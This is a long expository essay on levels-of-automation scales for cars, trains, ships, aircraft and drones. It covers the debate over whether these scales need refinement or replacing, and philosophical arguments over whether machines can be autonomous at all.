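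The new grade describes a real job and lets a railway run trains when it is short of licensed drivers. Its number is less helpful, because the attendant's work is not halfway between two other jobs. The important question is how far the railway relies on the attendant to spot an obstacle. If it relies on the attendant heavily, the attendant does the watching that defines the driver's job at Grade 2, but if it hardly does, the train is close to Grade 3 with the attendant in a particular seat. Inagaki's Level 6.5, in which the system announces an action that the human cannot veto, also has a halfway number but is more sharply defined.

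The International Maritime Organization chose four "degrees of autonomy" in 2018 for a review of how its treaties would apply to autonomous ships. The first covers ships with automated processes and a crew aboard, the second remotely controlled ships with a crew aboard, the third remotely controlled ships without a crew, and the fourth ships whose operating system makes its own decisions. The organization said that the degrees were not a hierarchy and that a ship could operate at more than one during a voyage.

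Those two provisos cover ships that change their arrangements between harbour and open sea, but not a ship whose software sets the course at night while the crew sleeps nearby, ready to take over. The first degree allows some unsupervised operation with a crew on hand, and the fourth covers software that decides for itself, so the ship fits both at the same moment. The degrees overlap because they classify ships both by where the people are and by who makes the decisions.

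The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning divides each of its three levels in two. Level 2, where a person and an AI system work as a team, splits into cooperation (2A), in which the system does tasks assigned to it in advance, and collaboration (2B), in which the person and the system can redivide the work as they go. This separates two different demands on a pilot, but it creates a new borderline case when a system with fixed tasks lets the pilot hand over one more during the flight.

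### Splits, exclusions and added dimensions

Most of these changes split a level, exclude a class of systems or add a dimension. The table groups the main changes by type, whether or not a standards body approved them.

| Patch | Kind | What it cured | What it left or opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2+ | Split | Capable and basic Level 2 cars shared a label | No agreed boundary, same driver's role |
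| Rail Grade 2.5 | Split | No grade for an unlicensed attendant in the cab | How much watching the attendant does |
| Aviation AI Levels 2A and 2B | Split | Fixed and changing divisions of work shared a level | Systems with a partly changeable division |
| "Sustained" automation only | Exclusion | Emergency braking looked like partial automation | Safety features differ within Level 0 |
| Remote assistance | Exclusion | Advisers could be mistaken for drivers | Path drawing, unlimited calls for help |
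| Operational design domain | Added dimension | "Driving mode" missed limits of place and time | The boundary between Levels 4 and 5 |

Adding a category between two others replaces one boundary with two. Railways once had to distinguish Grade 2 from Grade 3, and now they have to distinguish Grade 2.5 from both. The extra boundary is worthwhile when the new category has a clear test, such as whether the person in the cab needs a driver's licence. Level 2+ has no such test, so the new name doesn't create a usable boundary.

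Excluding a system can make a scale consistent immediately, because a system outside the scope cannot fit two levels or fall between them. But someone may still need to classify that system. For example, a parent comparing two Level 0 cars for a new driver would want to know which one brakes for pedestrians. Exclusions can also go too far, as the ban on driverless vehicles at Level 3 did, and a later edition then has to readmit some of what an earlier one excluded.

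Adding a dimension has had mixed results. In 2021, SAE International supplemented its levels and the operational design domain with three types of feature, based on how much of a trip they cover. *Manoeuvre-based* features perform one narrow task, such as parking. *Sub-trip* features need a person to do all the driving for at least part of every trip, and *full-trip* features drive the whole way. The types help explain why a car with a Level 4 motorway feature still needs a steering wheel. But a feature that only parks the car leaves the rest of the trip to a person, so it also meets the definition of a sub-trip feature. The standard lists parking features under both types.

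The operational design domain worked better because it specifies the conditions in which a system can drive, which the division of labour leaves open. A system that does all the driving and provides its own fallback may still be unable to do so in snow. Engineers can therefore narrow or widen the domain of a Level 4 feature without changing its level, until they remove the last restriction and it becomes Level 5. The boundary between Levels 4 and 5 is the only one that still depends on the conditions as well as on who does the work, and it is where the standard has needed exceptions for national borders, business decisions and regions of the world.

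## The view that the categories are immature

People who think the categories are immature can accept all these faults and still want to keep the levels. They think the definitions are too coarse and researchers know too little about how people behave at each level, but that more work can fix both problems. David Kaber, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, argued this in 2018 in *Issues in Human–Automation Interaction Modeling*, the lead paper in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Other specialists replied in the same issue, where some supported him and some called for a different approach altogether.

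Kaber had himself helped write a scale with Mica Endsley, who studies situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them). It had ten levels, from manual control to full automation. According to *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, they found that people performed best at low to intermediate levels and recovered less well from failures at higher ones.

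### Coarse levels and inconsistent results

Kaber accepts that experiments on levels have given inconsistent results. Jamieson and Skraaning agree in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, but they conclude that the whole approach may have to be abandoned. Kaber instead wants finer-grained levels, each with a description of how people respond to it, so that a designer could look up the likely effects of a proposed division of work.

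Coarse definitions could produce conflicting results even if people respond to automation in quite regular ways. Suppose two laboratories test Sheridan and Verplank's Level 5, where the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. In one laboratory the computer gives its reasons and makes a proposal every minute, while in the other it gives no reasons and makes a proposal every five seconds. The first group of operators follows the situation well, but the second approves nearly everything without looking. Level 5 would then appear to have no consistent effect on people. If the definition had covered pace and reasons, the two systems would have fallen into separate categories, and each might have had a consistent effect.

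This explanation can also be too convenient. Two experiments always differ in some detail, so anyone can blame conflicting results on a detail that the definition left out. The missing detail explains the conflict only if someone names it before the next experiment and the results confirm that it matters.

### A fuller Level 3

Kaber illustrated his point with the car industry's scale. *AutoRally* (2018), a paper about a self-driving test vehicle, reprints SAE International's early definition of Level 3, with its expectation that the driver "will respond appropriately to a request to intervene". A designer can learn from this definition who has which job, but not how quickly drivers respond, how many fail to, or what they know about the traffic when the request comes.

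Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, explains that his extension was meant to fill in the consequences for the driver's performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong. For a motorway feature, the entry might record that workload is low in steady traffic but jumps when the car reaches roadworks and prompts the driver for help. It might also record how many drivers can say where the nearest vehicles are after ten minutes of reading.

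According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber also argued that Level 3 should involve more human work in navigating, monitoring the surroundings, and monitoring the system and intervening.

Monitoring the surroundings is the difficult item, because J3016 assigns it to the system at Level 3. If a car is safe only when the driver also watches the road, J3016 puts it at Level 2. Kaber may be recommending that drivers stay involved so that they can take over at short notice, which is sensible but describes a different division of work from Level 3's. Or he may be describing what drivers must do in practice to be ready, whatever the standard assigns to them. A refined scale would have to separate what drivers are supposed to do, which a court needs to know, from what they will actually do, which a designer needs to know.

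Some consequences of automation take years to appear. Kaber points out that early driving automation handles common, minor hazards and leaves the moderately difficult ones to the driver, who now gets less practice. If drivers lose their skills faster than engineers can automate those harder hazards, adding automation can make driving less safe for a time. Pilots had the same problem when airliners introduced computerised cockpits. A definition that only divides tasks between driver and system doesn't capture this loss of skill, because the division of tasks stays the same.

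### A refinement that worked

The best precedent for Kaber's programme is the four-stage model that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, which fixed a specific fault in the ten-level list. Some air traffic software spots aircraft heading for a collision but leaves the remedy to the controller. This software doesn't fit Level 1, where the person does the whole job up to carrying it out, because it finds the problem itself. It doesn't fit Level 2 because it offers no options. The four-stage model closes this gap by giving the system a separate level for each stage.

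The researchers kept most of the old list but narrowed its scope. In MITRE's *Automation in Aviation*, the 2000 version has the heading "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection". Someone who thinks the categories are immature would see this as the right kind of progress, because the revision explained why the earlier scale had worked for some systems and failed for others, and kept the part that worked.

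Adding stages filled a gap between kinds of work but did not remove the overlaps within each kind. A route planner that shows every route and recommends one still fits two levels of the list, both now within the deciding stage.

### Wickens and Endsley

Christopher Wickens, who developed the 2000 model with two coauthors, defended it in his special issue paper, *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argues that both simplifying and elaborating the model can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design.

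The *degree of automation* simplifies the stages and levels by combining them into a single ranking. A system has a higher degree if it automates later stages of the task, or automates a given stage further. Designers can then consider a single trade-off, in which a higher degree should help while the automation works and hurt when it fails. The ranking is obvious when one system is higher than another at every stage, but if one does more of the analysing and the other more of the acting, someone has to decide how much each stage counts.

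As Kaber summarises the reply, the model has to be elaborated to account for jumps in people's responses, which do not always change smoothly as the degree of automation rises. For example, operators might stay alert through several increases and then lose track of events once the machine starts choosing for them. A designer who knew where that happened could keep the automation just below that point.

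Kaber wants more detail about each level, while Wickens wants a usable simplification, with detail added where people's behaviour departs from it. A simple ranking needs far less evidence than a detailed account of each level, because experiments on different systems can all contribute to one trend, but it will be wrong about any system whose details matter more than its rank.

Endsley's position is evident from the title of her reply, "Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design". She considers levels useful but wants a broader model around them. *From Here to Autonomy*, her 2017 paper, describes what she calls the automation conundrum, in which people overseeing a system lose situation awareness and become less able to take over as it becomes more autonomous and reliable. Her model of human oversight treats the level of automation as one of several design choices, along with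 whether the division of work can change during the job and how detailed the person's instructions have to be. Her slides, *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, add attention, trust and the person's engagement in the task.

Endsley's model offers another explanation for the inconsistent experiments. Two Level 2 cars could have identical controls, but one might make a mistake every ten minutes and the other every ten months. Drivers of the first car will probably keep watching the road, and drivers of the second may well stop. Both cars are correctly classified, and no finer definition of the driver's role would separate them. On this explanation, the inconsistent results don't show that the levels are badly drawn, but a level alone predicts little.

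### Keeping a flawed model until there is a better one

Kaber also argues that designers should not lose the levels before they have a replacement. Engineers have to divide work between people and machines even if the theory is incomplete. If human factors researchers withdraw their tables, engineers will fall back on habit or automate whatever is easiest. Kaber considers the tables "handy" and the best that researchers can currently offer.

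He has support in industry. Ruscio, Metge and colleagues (2024), in *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, present a new scale from Airbus, with six levels at each of the four stages. They list many faults in earlier scales, including distinctions so unclear that even experts struggle to assign levels, and conclude: "Better taxonomies may be required, but still taxonomies are required for system design." To people who would rather study teamwork between humans and machines, they give the same reply as Kaber, that it is hard to work out what a person and a computer depend on each other for without first knowing what each does.

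The car industry has a further reason for caution because its scale is already in wide use. Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, notes that J3016 does not define the requirements for changing levels safely, but thinks improving the levels makes more sense than starting again. He suggests describing the person's role more plainly, with the system assisting the driver at Levels 1 and 2, the driver assisting the system at Level 3, and the driver becoming a passenger at Levels 4 and 5.

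The argument is much stronger for describing systems than for predicting how people will behave. Any design team needs some record of who does what, even a crude one, but a poor prediction can be worse than none because a team that trusts it may skip a test that would have exposed the problem. Without a table, the team does not always have to guess, since it can build a prototype and watch people use it. In a reply to Kaber quoted by EE World, Sheridan, who helped to invent the levels, doubts that dividing work between people and machines can become a science and expects large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

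Kaber's 2019 scheme includes methods other than levels. A team starts with levels to find workable divisions of labour, uses his more detailed descriptions to design the parts, and studies how people and machines depend on each other once it has a prototype. Several of the methods for the later stages come from people who replied to him in the special issue.

### The data that might never exist

Finer descriptions need evidence about how people perform, and an old objection is that there will never be enough of it. In 1985 the human factors researcher H. E. Price reviewed methods for dividing work between people and machines and found that they required large amounts of numerical data about human performance, which researchers would have to adjust for each new design's conditions. "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will," he wrote. Jamieson and Skraaning, who quote him,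 thought the next three decades had proved him right.

Six levels of automation at each of four stages allow 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 profiles. Testing each profile with 20 different people would require 25,920 participants, and the results would apply only to one task, one screen layout and one amount of training. Kaber wants figures for abnormal conditions as well as normal ones, which doubles the number of combinations to test.

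Defenders can fairly reply that nobody needs to test the whole table, since many profiles make no sense and a design team usually compares only a handful. Testing three candidates on 20 people each takes only 60 people. But the team is then testing its own designs directly, and would get the same answer without giving them level numbers.

A more promising reply is that data have become much easier to collect since 1985. Catherine Burns, who broadly agrees with Kaber, argues in *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018) that mass data collection makes a more data-driven approach possible, alongside richer models, more complex laboratory studies and studies of people's ordinary use of automation. Kaber similarly proposes that engineers record how people perform with a system in service and add the results to the description of its level, for use in the next design.

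This answers the part of Price's objection about quantity. A fleet of cars can record millions of hours of steering, braking and takeovers, and cameras can record where drivers look. What a driver understood is harder to record, and the serious failures that matter most are rare. The data also come from existing designs, whereas Price was concerned with new ones. Records from last year's motorway feature should be a good guide to this year's slightly improved version, but a poor one to the first car that lets its driver sleep.

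### What should happen if the categories are only immature

If the faults come from immaturity, they should become less common as the scales improve. Later versions should leave fewer systems without a level, different people should agree more often on a system's level, and the levels should predict people's performance better.

*Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, a 2024 review, covers 43 studies of software that analyses health data to support decisions. The reviewers could assign one of Sheridan's levels in only 24 of them, with three at Level 4, ten at Level 5 and eleven at Level 7. The other 19 studies, or 44 per cent, give a rough baseline for judging whether newer scales leave fewer systems without a level. Some of these studies may have described their software too briefly to classify, so the figure may overstate the gaps in the scale.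 A fair comparison would apply an old and a new scale to the same well-described systems, and would count a system that the new scale excludes as still lacking a level.

A revised scale can repeat the faults of earlier ones. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) extends an eight-level NASA scale to uncrewed naval boats. It gives each level a name, which is easier to remember than a number, and states whether the person is in, on or out of the loop. At Level 4, "task delegation", the operator chooses from proposed tasks, but the boat proceeds by itself if the operator does not choose in time. At Level 5, "play delegation", the boat selects one of several preset plans and the operator has a limited time to veto it. A boat that shows a preset plan for thirty seconds and then carries it out unless the operator objects comes close to fitting both levels, yet the operator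 is "in the loop" at one and only "on the loop" at the other.

Raters using a scale with few levels will often agree by chance, so a measure of agreement needs to correct for this. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 systems with an old scale, and would agree on 40 by chance alone. Kappa is (70 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) = 0.5. With a finer scale they agree on only 64, but would agree on 20 by chance, so kappa is (64 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) = 0.55. The finer scale does slightly better even though the raters disagreed more often. Ruscio and colleagues provide a decision tree to help people assign levels, which should raise agreement if unclear wording was the problem. Van Tuijn and colleagues consulted four naval experts, but asked them to assess interfaces rather than classify systems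 independently, so their study does not measure agreement.

The hardest test of a scale is how well it accounts for human performance. A scale with more categories will nearly always fit old experiments better because it has more ways to sort them, so researchers have to compare scales on experiments that nobody drew on when writing the levels. Kaber accepts that if researchers cannot connect the descriptions of levels to how people perform, the descriptions have "little import" for design.

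## The view that levels are the wrong model

Kaber wants researchers to collect more facts about how people behave at each level. In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan diagnosed a similar problem differently. Twelve years after Fitts published his list of what people and machines do best, engineers still had no dependable method for dividing work between the two. Jordan wrote that when a discipline stays stuck despite years of hard work, the trouble probably lies in "faulty concepts" that prevent it from organizing the facts it already has.

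Jordan accepted the facts in Fitts's list but objected to comparing people with machines at all, as de Winter and Dodou (2011) explain in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. He argued that if an engineer can describe a person's work in the terms used for a machine, someone can eventually build a machine to do it, and designers who think this way end up removing the person. Jordan wanted people and machines to complement each other, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible. Machines have become much more flexible since 1963, which weakens that contrast but not his point about stalled research.

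In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning applied Jordan's argument to levels of automation. They trace the idea of levels to Fitts's 1951 report, which distinguished four degrees of automatic control for air traffic, and argue that it has not produced reliable predictions in the more than 65 years since. They see no systematic flaw in the methods of the experiments, which include their own in nuclear control-room simulators, so they suspect the concept is at fault.

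A long run of mixed results is weak evidence against levels by itself, since a sound concept applied to a very hard problem could produce the same results. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude more cautiously than Jordan, calling faulty concepts "as likely" an explanation as too few facts. Critics of levels therefore need to show what is wrong with the concept.

### What automation does to the person's work

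Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. (MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for lists like Fitts's.) They reject the assumption that automation simply subtracts from a person's work. Levels suggest this assumption because they record how a person and a machine share a task. Instead of asking what people and machines should each do, Dekker and Woods say, designers should ask "How do we make them get along together?"

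Suppose a security guard watches camera screens for ten hours a day, and software takes over six of those hours. The guard still has four hours of watching, plus tasks that weren't part of the original ten: checking the software's alarms, working out what it has missed, and adjusting it when the lighting changes. The guard may also have a poorer sense of what a normal evening looks like, having watched less of it.

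In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues compare what automation promises with what people experience. Automation is supposed to free a person's attention and require less knowledge, but it often gives them more things to keep track of and requires different knowledge. They also cite a "law of stretched systems", under which people use any improvement to do more work, or do it faster, so the workload doesn't fall as promised.

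The Predator drone illustrates both effects. According to the Defense Science Board, the extra data it collected raised the number of analysts needed by 30 per cent, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on the ground. It was not unusual for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. But commanders had also raised their demands, from an expected 20 patrol orbits to 85 running day and night, so these figures can't separate the work added by automation from the work added by higher demand.

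Defenders of levels can reply that a better scale would allocate the new tasks too. J3016 already does this in part, since the task of supervising the system at Level 2 exists only because of the automation. The disagreement is then about whether designers can know the new tasks in advance. If they can, adding those tasks to the scale would be enough. Dekker and Woods think the new strengths and weaknesses often surprise everyone, in which case designers would have to watch people use the machine before they could list the tasks.

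### A mission has no single level

The Defense Science Board's objection that one system can be at several levels at once applies even if automation affects the person's work only as expected. A profile answers part of this objection. But Jamieson and Skraaning argue that as researchers add separate hierarchies for stages of work and system functions, and let each level vary with circumstances, the profile becomes closer to a description of one particular system and tells a designer less about any other. For example, a profile of a drone with five functions and three mission phases would need fifteen entries.

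Even for a single function, the order of the levels can mislead. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that producing options seems a smaller role than selecting one, but may give a machine more power if it filters the options and the person cannot see the rest. For example, one recruitment program might cut 200 applicants to five and let a manager choose, while another might recommend one applicant but show all 200. Later versions of Sheridan's list rank narrowing the options at a lower level than suggesting one. Yet the first program rejects 195 applicants the manager never sees, while the second lets the manager choose any of the 200.

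### From a description to a roadmap

Sheridan and Verplank presented their levels in 1978 as a three-page table. According to Johnson and colleagues, it had one column for the person's functions and another for the computer's, with arrows showing how each led to the next. The table's title limited it to decisions about "a single elemental decisive step". Later writers usually left out the person's column and the arrows, reproduced a short list that mostly describes what the computer does, and applied it to whole systems.

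The Defense Science Board found the US armed services using levels as development roadmaps, with each level as a milestone. A programme that has to reach the next level will work on functions that count towards it, such as automatic navigation. It has less reason to improve the displays that show operators what the aircraft is doing, because better displays don't raise the level. The Board writes that such programmes produced brittle designs, and that the services had to fill the gaps with extra staff.

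The Board concluded that the military was using too little automation. Small drones often needed two soldiers, one to fly and one to watch the raw video. The Board argued that, with existing software, one part-time operator could run several drones by telling them what kind of object to look for and where. This proposal redesigns the whole job around what the soldiers want to find out, whereas a roadmap would start from the drone's next level.

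The evidence that roadmaps caused the brittle designs is weaker. The task force relied on briefings and its own observations, and didn't compare programmes that used levels with similar programmes that didn't. It also blamed the rush to send drones to war before anyone had worked out how to use them or train people properly, and that rush could have produced the same designs.

Some engineers in other industries have also found little use for levels. Airlines dropped them from their flight-deck policies, and Jamieson and Skraaning describe a similar reaction among people who automate oil drilling. At a workshop in 2014, Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, said that a technical group had been reviewing levels over its previous five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes. He said the group considered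 levels an abstraction not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. One workshop is a small sample, but the scales were supposed to help these designers.

### The same case against Level 2 cars

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, an engineer at Apple, died when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla said that he knew its Autopilot system was imperfect, and that the crash could only have happened if he was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga argue that such accidents stem from the levels themselves, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had adopted from J3016.

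They compare the Level 2 driver to someone on a two-person team where only the partner has the instructions. The partner may stop at any moment without warning, and the driver's counterpart must then finish the job immediately and is at fault for any failure. J3016 similarly requires the driver to decide when using the system is appropriate and to take over all the driving immediately when necessary. It doesn't specify how the car should help the driver do either.

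Canellas and Haga then apply a legal test of foreseeability. A designer may be liable if, at the time of an accident, scientists already knew of a systematic link between accidents of that kind and a precaution the designer had not taken. Researchers have known since the 1950s that people cannot monitor machines reliably for long periods. Canellas and Haga conclude that the crashes were foreseeable and that the drivers were not solely to blame.

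This is a strong argument against selling cars that depend on unaided human supervision, but a weaker one against levels. SAE International states that J3016 is not a specification and imposes no requirements. A carmaker can add a camera to a Level 2 car to check whether the driver is watching the road, and the car stays at Level 2. The levels therefore allow good design, but they don't distinguish it from bad design. That is still a problem for a regulator who relies on them, because the same rule then applies to cars that support their drivers well and cars that don't.

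Canellas and Haga also complain that the names of the levels, such as "partial driving automation", describe only the machine. The new descriptions in the 2026 edition of J3016 partly address this complaint, but the driver's job is as hard as before.

### Why levels appeal anyway

Levels could be the wrong model and still be popular because they seem simple. Jamieson and Skraaning say that levels offer an "intuitive" description and an "apparently concise" aid for a messy design problem. A manager can learn six levels in a few minutes and use them in a meeting. Difficulties appear later, when engineers have to decide what happens on the screen at a particular moment.

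Numbering the levels also makes development look like steady progress towards full automation. A sponsor can check whether a programme has kept to a plan such as "Level 2 this year, Level 4 in five years". Helping operators notice bad routes sooner may be a more valuable improvement, but it has no obvious place on the scale and no defined endpoint.

Fitts's list survived decades of criticism for similar reasons, although Fitts himself called his effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. De Winter and Dodou judge the list by criteria that philosophers and psychologists use for scientific theories, including simplicity, interpretability and how widely it applies. They argue that it does well because it captures the broad regularity that people automate what machines do better. More detailed methods described particular systems more precisely but applied to fewer systems.

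### The Board's three views of a system

The Defense Science Board proposed replacing levels with three views of a design. The *cognitive echelon view* covers people at different ranks. A vehicle operator controls movement and sensors, a team leader plans and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the wider situation and prepares for contingencies. The *timeline view* follows the mission from preparation and take-off, through its main part, to landing and data processing. The *trade space view* consists of five balances that new automation can upset.

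| What the design has to balance | What the team should ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Best performance and resilience | Does it work well only in situations its designers expected? | Surprising breakdowns, or more staff and training than promised |
| Efficiency and thoroughness | Will anyone notice when the plan stops fitting events? | The system keeps following an outdated plan |
| Central and distributed control | Which decisions belong to one unit, and which to many? | Commanders micromanage, or operators miss side effects |
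| Local and wide views | Can people see both the detail and the whole area? | Too much data and slow decisions |
| Short-term and long-term goals | Who looks after the immediate task, and who the wider mission? | Groups shift risk or blame to each other |

A design team could combine the first two views in a grid, with three ranks down the side and three phases across the top, and write in each box what people do and what software does. Adding automatic landing to a reconnaissance drone, for example, would mainly change the operator's box for the last phase, because a pilot would no longer land the aircraft by hand. It would also change the team leader's box, because someone has to tell the software which runway to use and what to do if that runway closes.

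The team then goes through the table. Automatic landing may work very well in ordinary weather and poorly in an unusual crosswind, which is a question of resilience. If a pilot is supposed to step in, the team has to decide how that pilot will stay in practice. The Board estimated that automating take-off and landing could affect 30 per cent of the Predator's operating costs, so the possible gain is large. The team finishes with a list of decisions and risks instead of a level number for the drone.

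The framework keeps more of the old approach than its language suggests. The Board still wants designers to allocate each cognitive function explicitly to a person or a computer, and it describes autonomy as a continuum from complete human control to extensive delegation. The Board mainly objects to assigning one number to a whole system. Dekker and Woods go further and reject allocation as the starting point.

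### Mapping who depends on whom

Johnson and colleagues offer a method, *interdependence analysis*, that is closer to what Dekker and Woods wanted. It lists what the person and the computer each do, as an ordinary allocation would, and also what each needs from the other to do it well. Johnson and colleagues worked through one generic decision, and the table below applies their entries to an operator who has to send a drone around a storm.

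| The person does | For this the person needs from the computer | The computer does | For this the computer needs from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for possible routes | Whether the planner is working and available | Finds routes | The request, and news about the storm |
| Asks it to select one | The list, a ranking and the reasons for it | Selects a route | The request, and preferences such as saving fuel |
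| Approves the route | The reasoning, and how confident the computer is | Starts flying it | Approval, and any limits, such as areas to avoid |
| Asks for a report | Progress, and changes in the weather | Reports | What to report, when, how and to whom |

A designer fills in such a table row by row, starting from the two columns of actions and asking what the other party could supply to make each action possible or better. Some dependencies are hard, meaning the work cannot go on without them. In this example, the drone cannot start the new route until the operator approves it. Others are soft, such as an unprompted warning that the storm is growing. The drone could finish its flight without giving it, but the operator would be worse informed. Johnson and colleagues think that support for soft dependencies distinguishes great teams from good ones.

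The designer can then test a proposed change, such as having the computer select a route as soon as it has found several, without waiting for the operator to ask. On a scale of levels, this would appear as a higher level of automation, but the table shows that the operator can no longer influence the selection by stating a preference first and may never see the rejected routes. The designer could keep the automatic selection but display the other routes and let the operator set preferences before take-off.

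The exercise can also expose missing functions. At Sheridan and Verplank's Level 6, the computer gives the person time to stop an action, yet Johnson and colleagues found no "stop" among the functions in the original table. They suspect that the table's step-by-step layout hid the omission, because stopping an action requires the person to watch while the computer works. In the storm example, "stops the flight" would need its own row, and the operator would need to see clearly how long they could still stop it.

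The drawback is that the analysis grows quickly with the number of participants. Two participants can depend on each other in two directions, so four steps give eight boxes of dependencies. With an operator, a commander, an analyst and two drones, there are 5 × 4 = 20 directions, and four steps give 80 boxes. Many would be empty, but someone still has to check them. Johnson and colleagues also claim "a great deal of predictive power" for interdependence, and support this with this kind of worked example rather than an experiment.

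### What defenders of levels reply

Several critics accept Sheridan's defence that his levels only laid out the possibilities. The Defense Science Board calls his scale a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given moment, and blames later readers for treating it as a series of steps to progress through. If they are right, the complaint about roadmaps is about a misuse of the scale. Sheridan agrees with part of that complaint. Canellas and Haga report that he gave NHTSA's categories as an example of levels that do not suit their context.

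This defence works for the 1978 list but not for the whole tradition. The four-stage model of 2000, which Sheridan helped to develop, includes a procedure for choosing levels. Johnson and colleagues object that the levels contribute little to this procedure except labels, because the designer still has to build one version, try it, build another and compare them.

Other replies criticize the proposed replacements. De Winter and Dodou write that theories of how people and machines complement each other are useful for showing what designers should consider, but give no explicit answer about whether to automate a particular function. These theories are also hard to test. The claim that machines should be "team players" fits almost any result, because any failure can be blamed on poor coordination. De Winter and Dodou cite Lintern, who thinks that anyone who gives up on allocating functions cannot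 expect engineers to take them seriously.

Jamieson and Skraaning share some of this caution, and warn that teamwork or trust could become as narrow a model as levels if researchers relied on it alone. But they argue that critics can reject a theory that predicts badly without supplying a replacement. They also list practical questions that arose in their work on highly automated nuclear plants, and say they found no useful guidance on these questions in research on levels. Should operators deal with many separate automated agents, or with one that represents them all? Should one crew member talk to the automation privately, or should the whole crew hear?

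None of the replacements for levels provides a short label. An interdependence table can help an engineer improve a drone, but it is too long for a sales brochure or the first line of a regulation. Some people who study allocation still ask who should do which job, but try to address other concerns too. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), for example, cites Dekker and Woods for the need to consider cooperation and ethics.

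### What further refinement should achieve

Even if levels are the wrong model, more careful definitions could fix some of their faults. A committee can close a gap by adding a category, and clearer wording can help two engineers assign the same level. On this view, however, such refinements are unlikely to make levels much better at predicting how people will perform with a new system. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will help, because the detail still describes how the work is divided.

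The critics disagree about how much a more detailed classification would help. If the Board is right that the main mistake is giving one level to a whole system, profiles that separate functions and phases should work noticeably better than single numbers. But Dekker and Woods's argument implies that even an accurate profile would miss the new work that appears when people adapt to the machine.

An experiment with the storm planner could help test these views against Kaber's. Researchers would build four versions. In two, the computer needs approval before it changes route, and in the other two it changes route unless the operator objects in time. One version of each pair shows the rejected routes and the computer's reasons, and the other shows only the selected route. The researchers would then plant some bad routes and count how many the operators catch. Kaber would expect the level to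 make a consistent difference once it was described in enough detail. The critics would expect the display to matter at least as much, even though changing it leaves the level the same. If the level made a large difference and the display hardly any, in this task and in others, the critics would have to explain why a concept they consider faulty predicted the results so well.

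## The view that autonomy is not a technical property

Some philosophers and engineers hold that autonomy is not a technical property, so an engineer could not find out how autonomous a drone is by inspecting it, as they could its weight, battery life or number of cameras. They may mean any of three things, and often don't distinguish between them. The first is that no machine can be autonomous. The second is that autonomy is a relation, so a machine is only ever independent of someone, for some task, in some setting. The third is that the word names two separate things, managing without help and being free from outside control. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and each has different consequences for a scale of autonomy.

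### Whether a machine can be autonomous at all

Immanuel Kant called a will autonomous if it follows laws it gives itself, and heteronomous if the laws come from outside. Patrik Stensson and Anders Jansson applied this contrast to technology in a 2014 paper in *Ergonomics*. They argue that being autonomous means having "the right to be wrong", that accountability and an understanding of real-life values justify this right, and that whoever has it is also beyond outside control. They conclude that technology cannot have these qualities.

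On this view, better engineering brings a machine no closer to autonomy. A surgeon might depart from the hospital's protocol because a patient's condition is unusual, and turn out to be wrong. Colleagues may still accept that the decision was the surgeon's to make, since the surgeon knew what the patient stood to lose and has to answer for the result. If surgical software departs from the protocol and harms the patient, the hospital reports a fault for the maker to correct, and doesn't treat the mistake as one the software was entitled to make. Skill doesn't explain the difference, because the software might make fewer mistakes than the surgeon.

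The philosopher Bruno Gransche also treats machines as heteronomous. A person can accept a rule as valid and still make an exception for themselves, but Gransche argues in *Normgiving Technology?* (2024) that no robot can. A car that was autonomous in the full sense could refuse to go to Munich because it would rather take the day off, which would make it useless as a car. A navigation program that learns may revise its own criteria for choosing a route, but it is still heteronomous on his view because someone else designed the learning procedure. Chatbots already decline some requests, but Gransche could reply that they do so under rules their makers trained into them.

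Helen Smith, Kerstin Eder and Jonathan Ives use the robot from the *Terminator* films to make a similar point, according to *Hasta la vista baby*, a summary by their research group, the TAS Functionality Node. The robot adapts and makes decisions, but they do not consider it autonomous because another agent set its overall goals and limits. They also object that calling a machine autonomous treats it as a moral agent that people could hold responsible, although nobody can fine or jail a computer.

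People also get their goals from outside, from parents, laws and traditions. Gransche answers this objection by saying that autonomy requires only the ability to accept or reject a goal as one's own, not to invent it. People can then still count as autonomous, but the distinction is hard to check, because a machine that really rejected a goal could behave exactly like one that followed a hidden rule for rejecting goals.

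The argument is even weaker as a claim about correct usage. The ancient Greeks applied the word "autonomy" to states that made their own laws, and Kant later applied it to individuals. Gransche, who recounts this history, admits that a critic who cites Kant to correct engineers can be corrected in turn by someone citing Herodotus.

Stensson and Jansson's worry about the effects of the word doesn't depend on its history. They describe six sources of confusion that interact in a vicious circle and reduce people's authority over their machines. For example, a company might call its scheduling software autonomous, leading managers to credit it with judgement and discourage staff from overruling it. Staff then intervene less, so the software appears to need no supervision, which seems to confirm the label.

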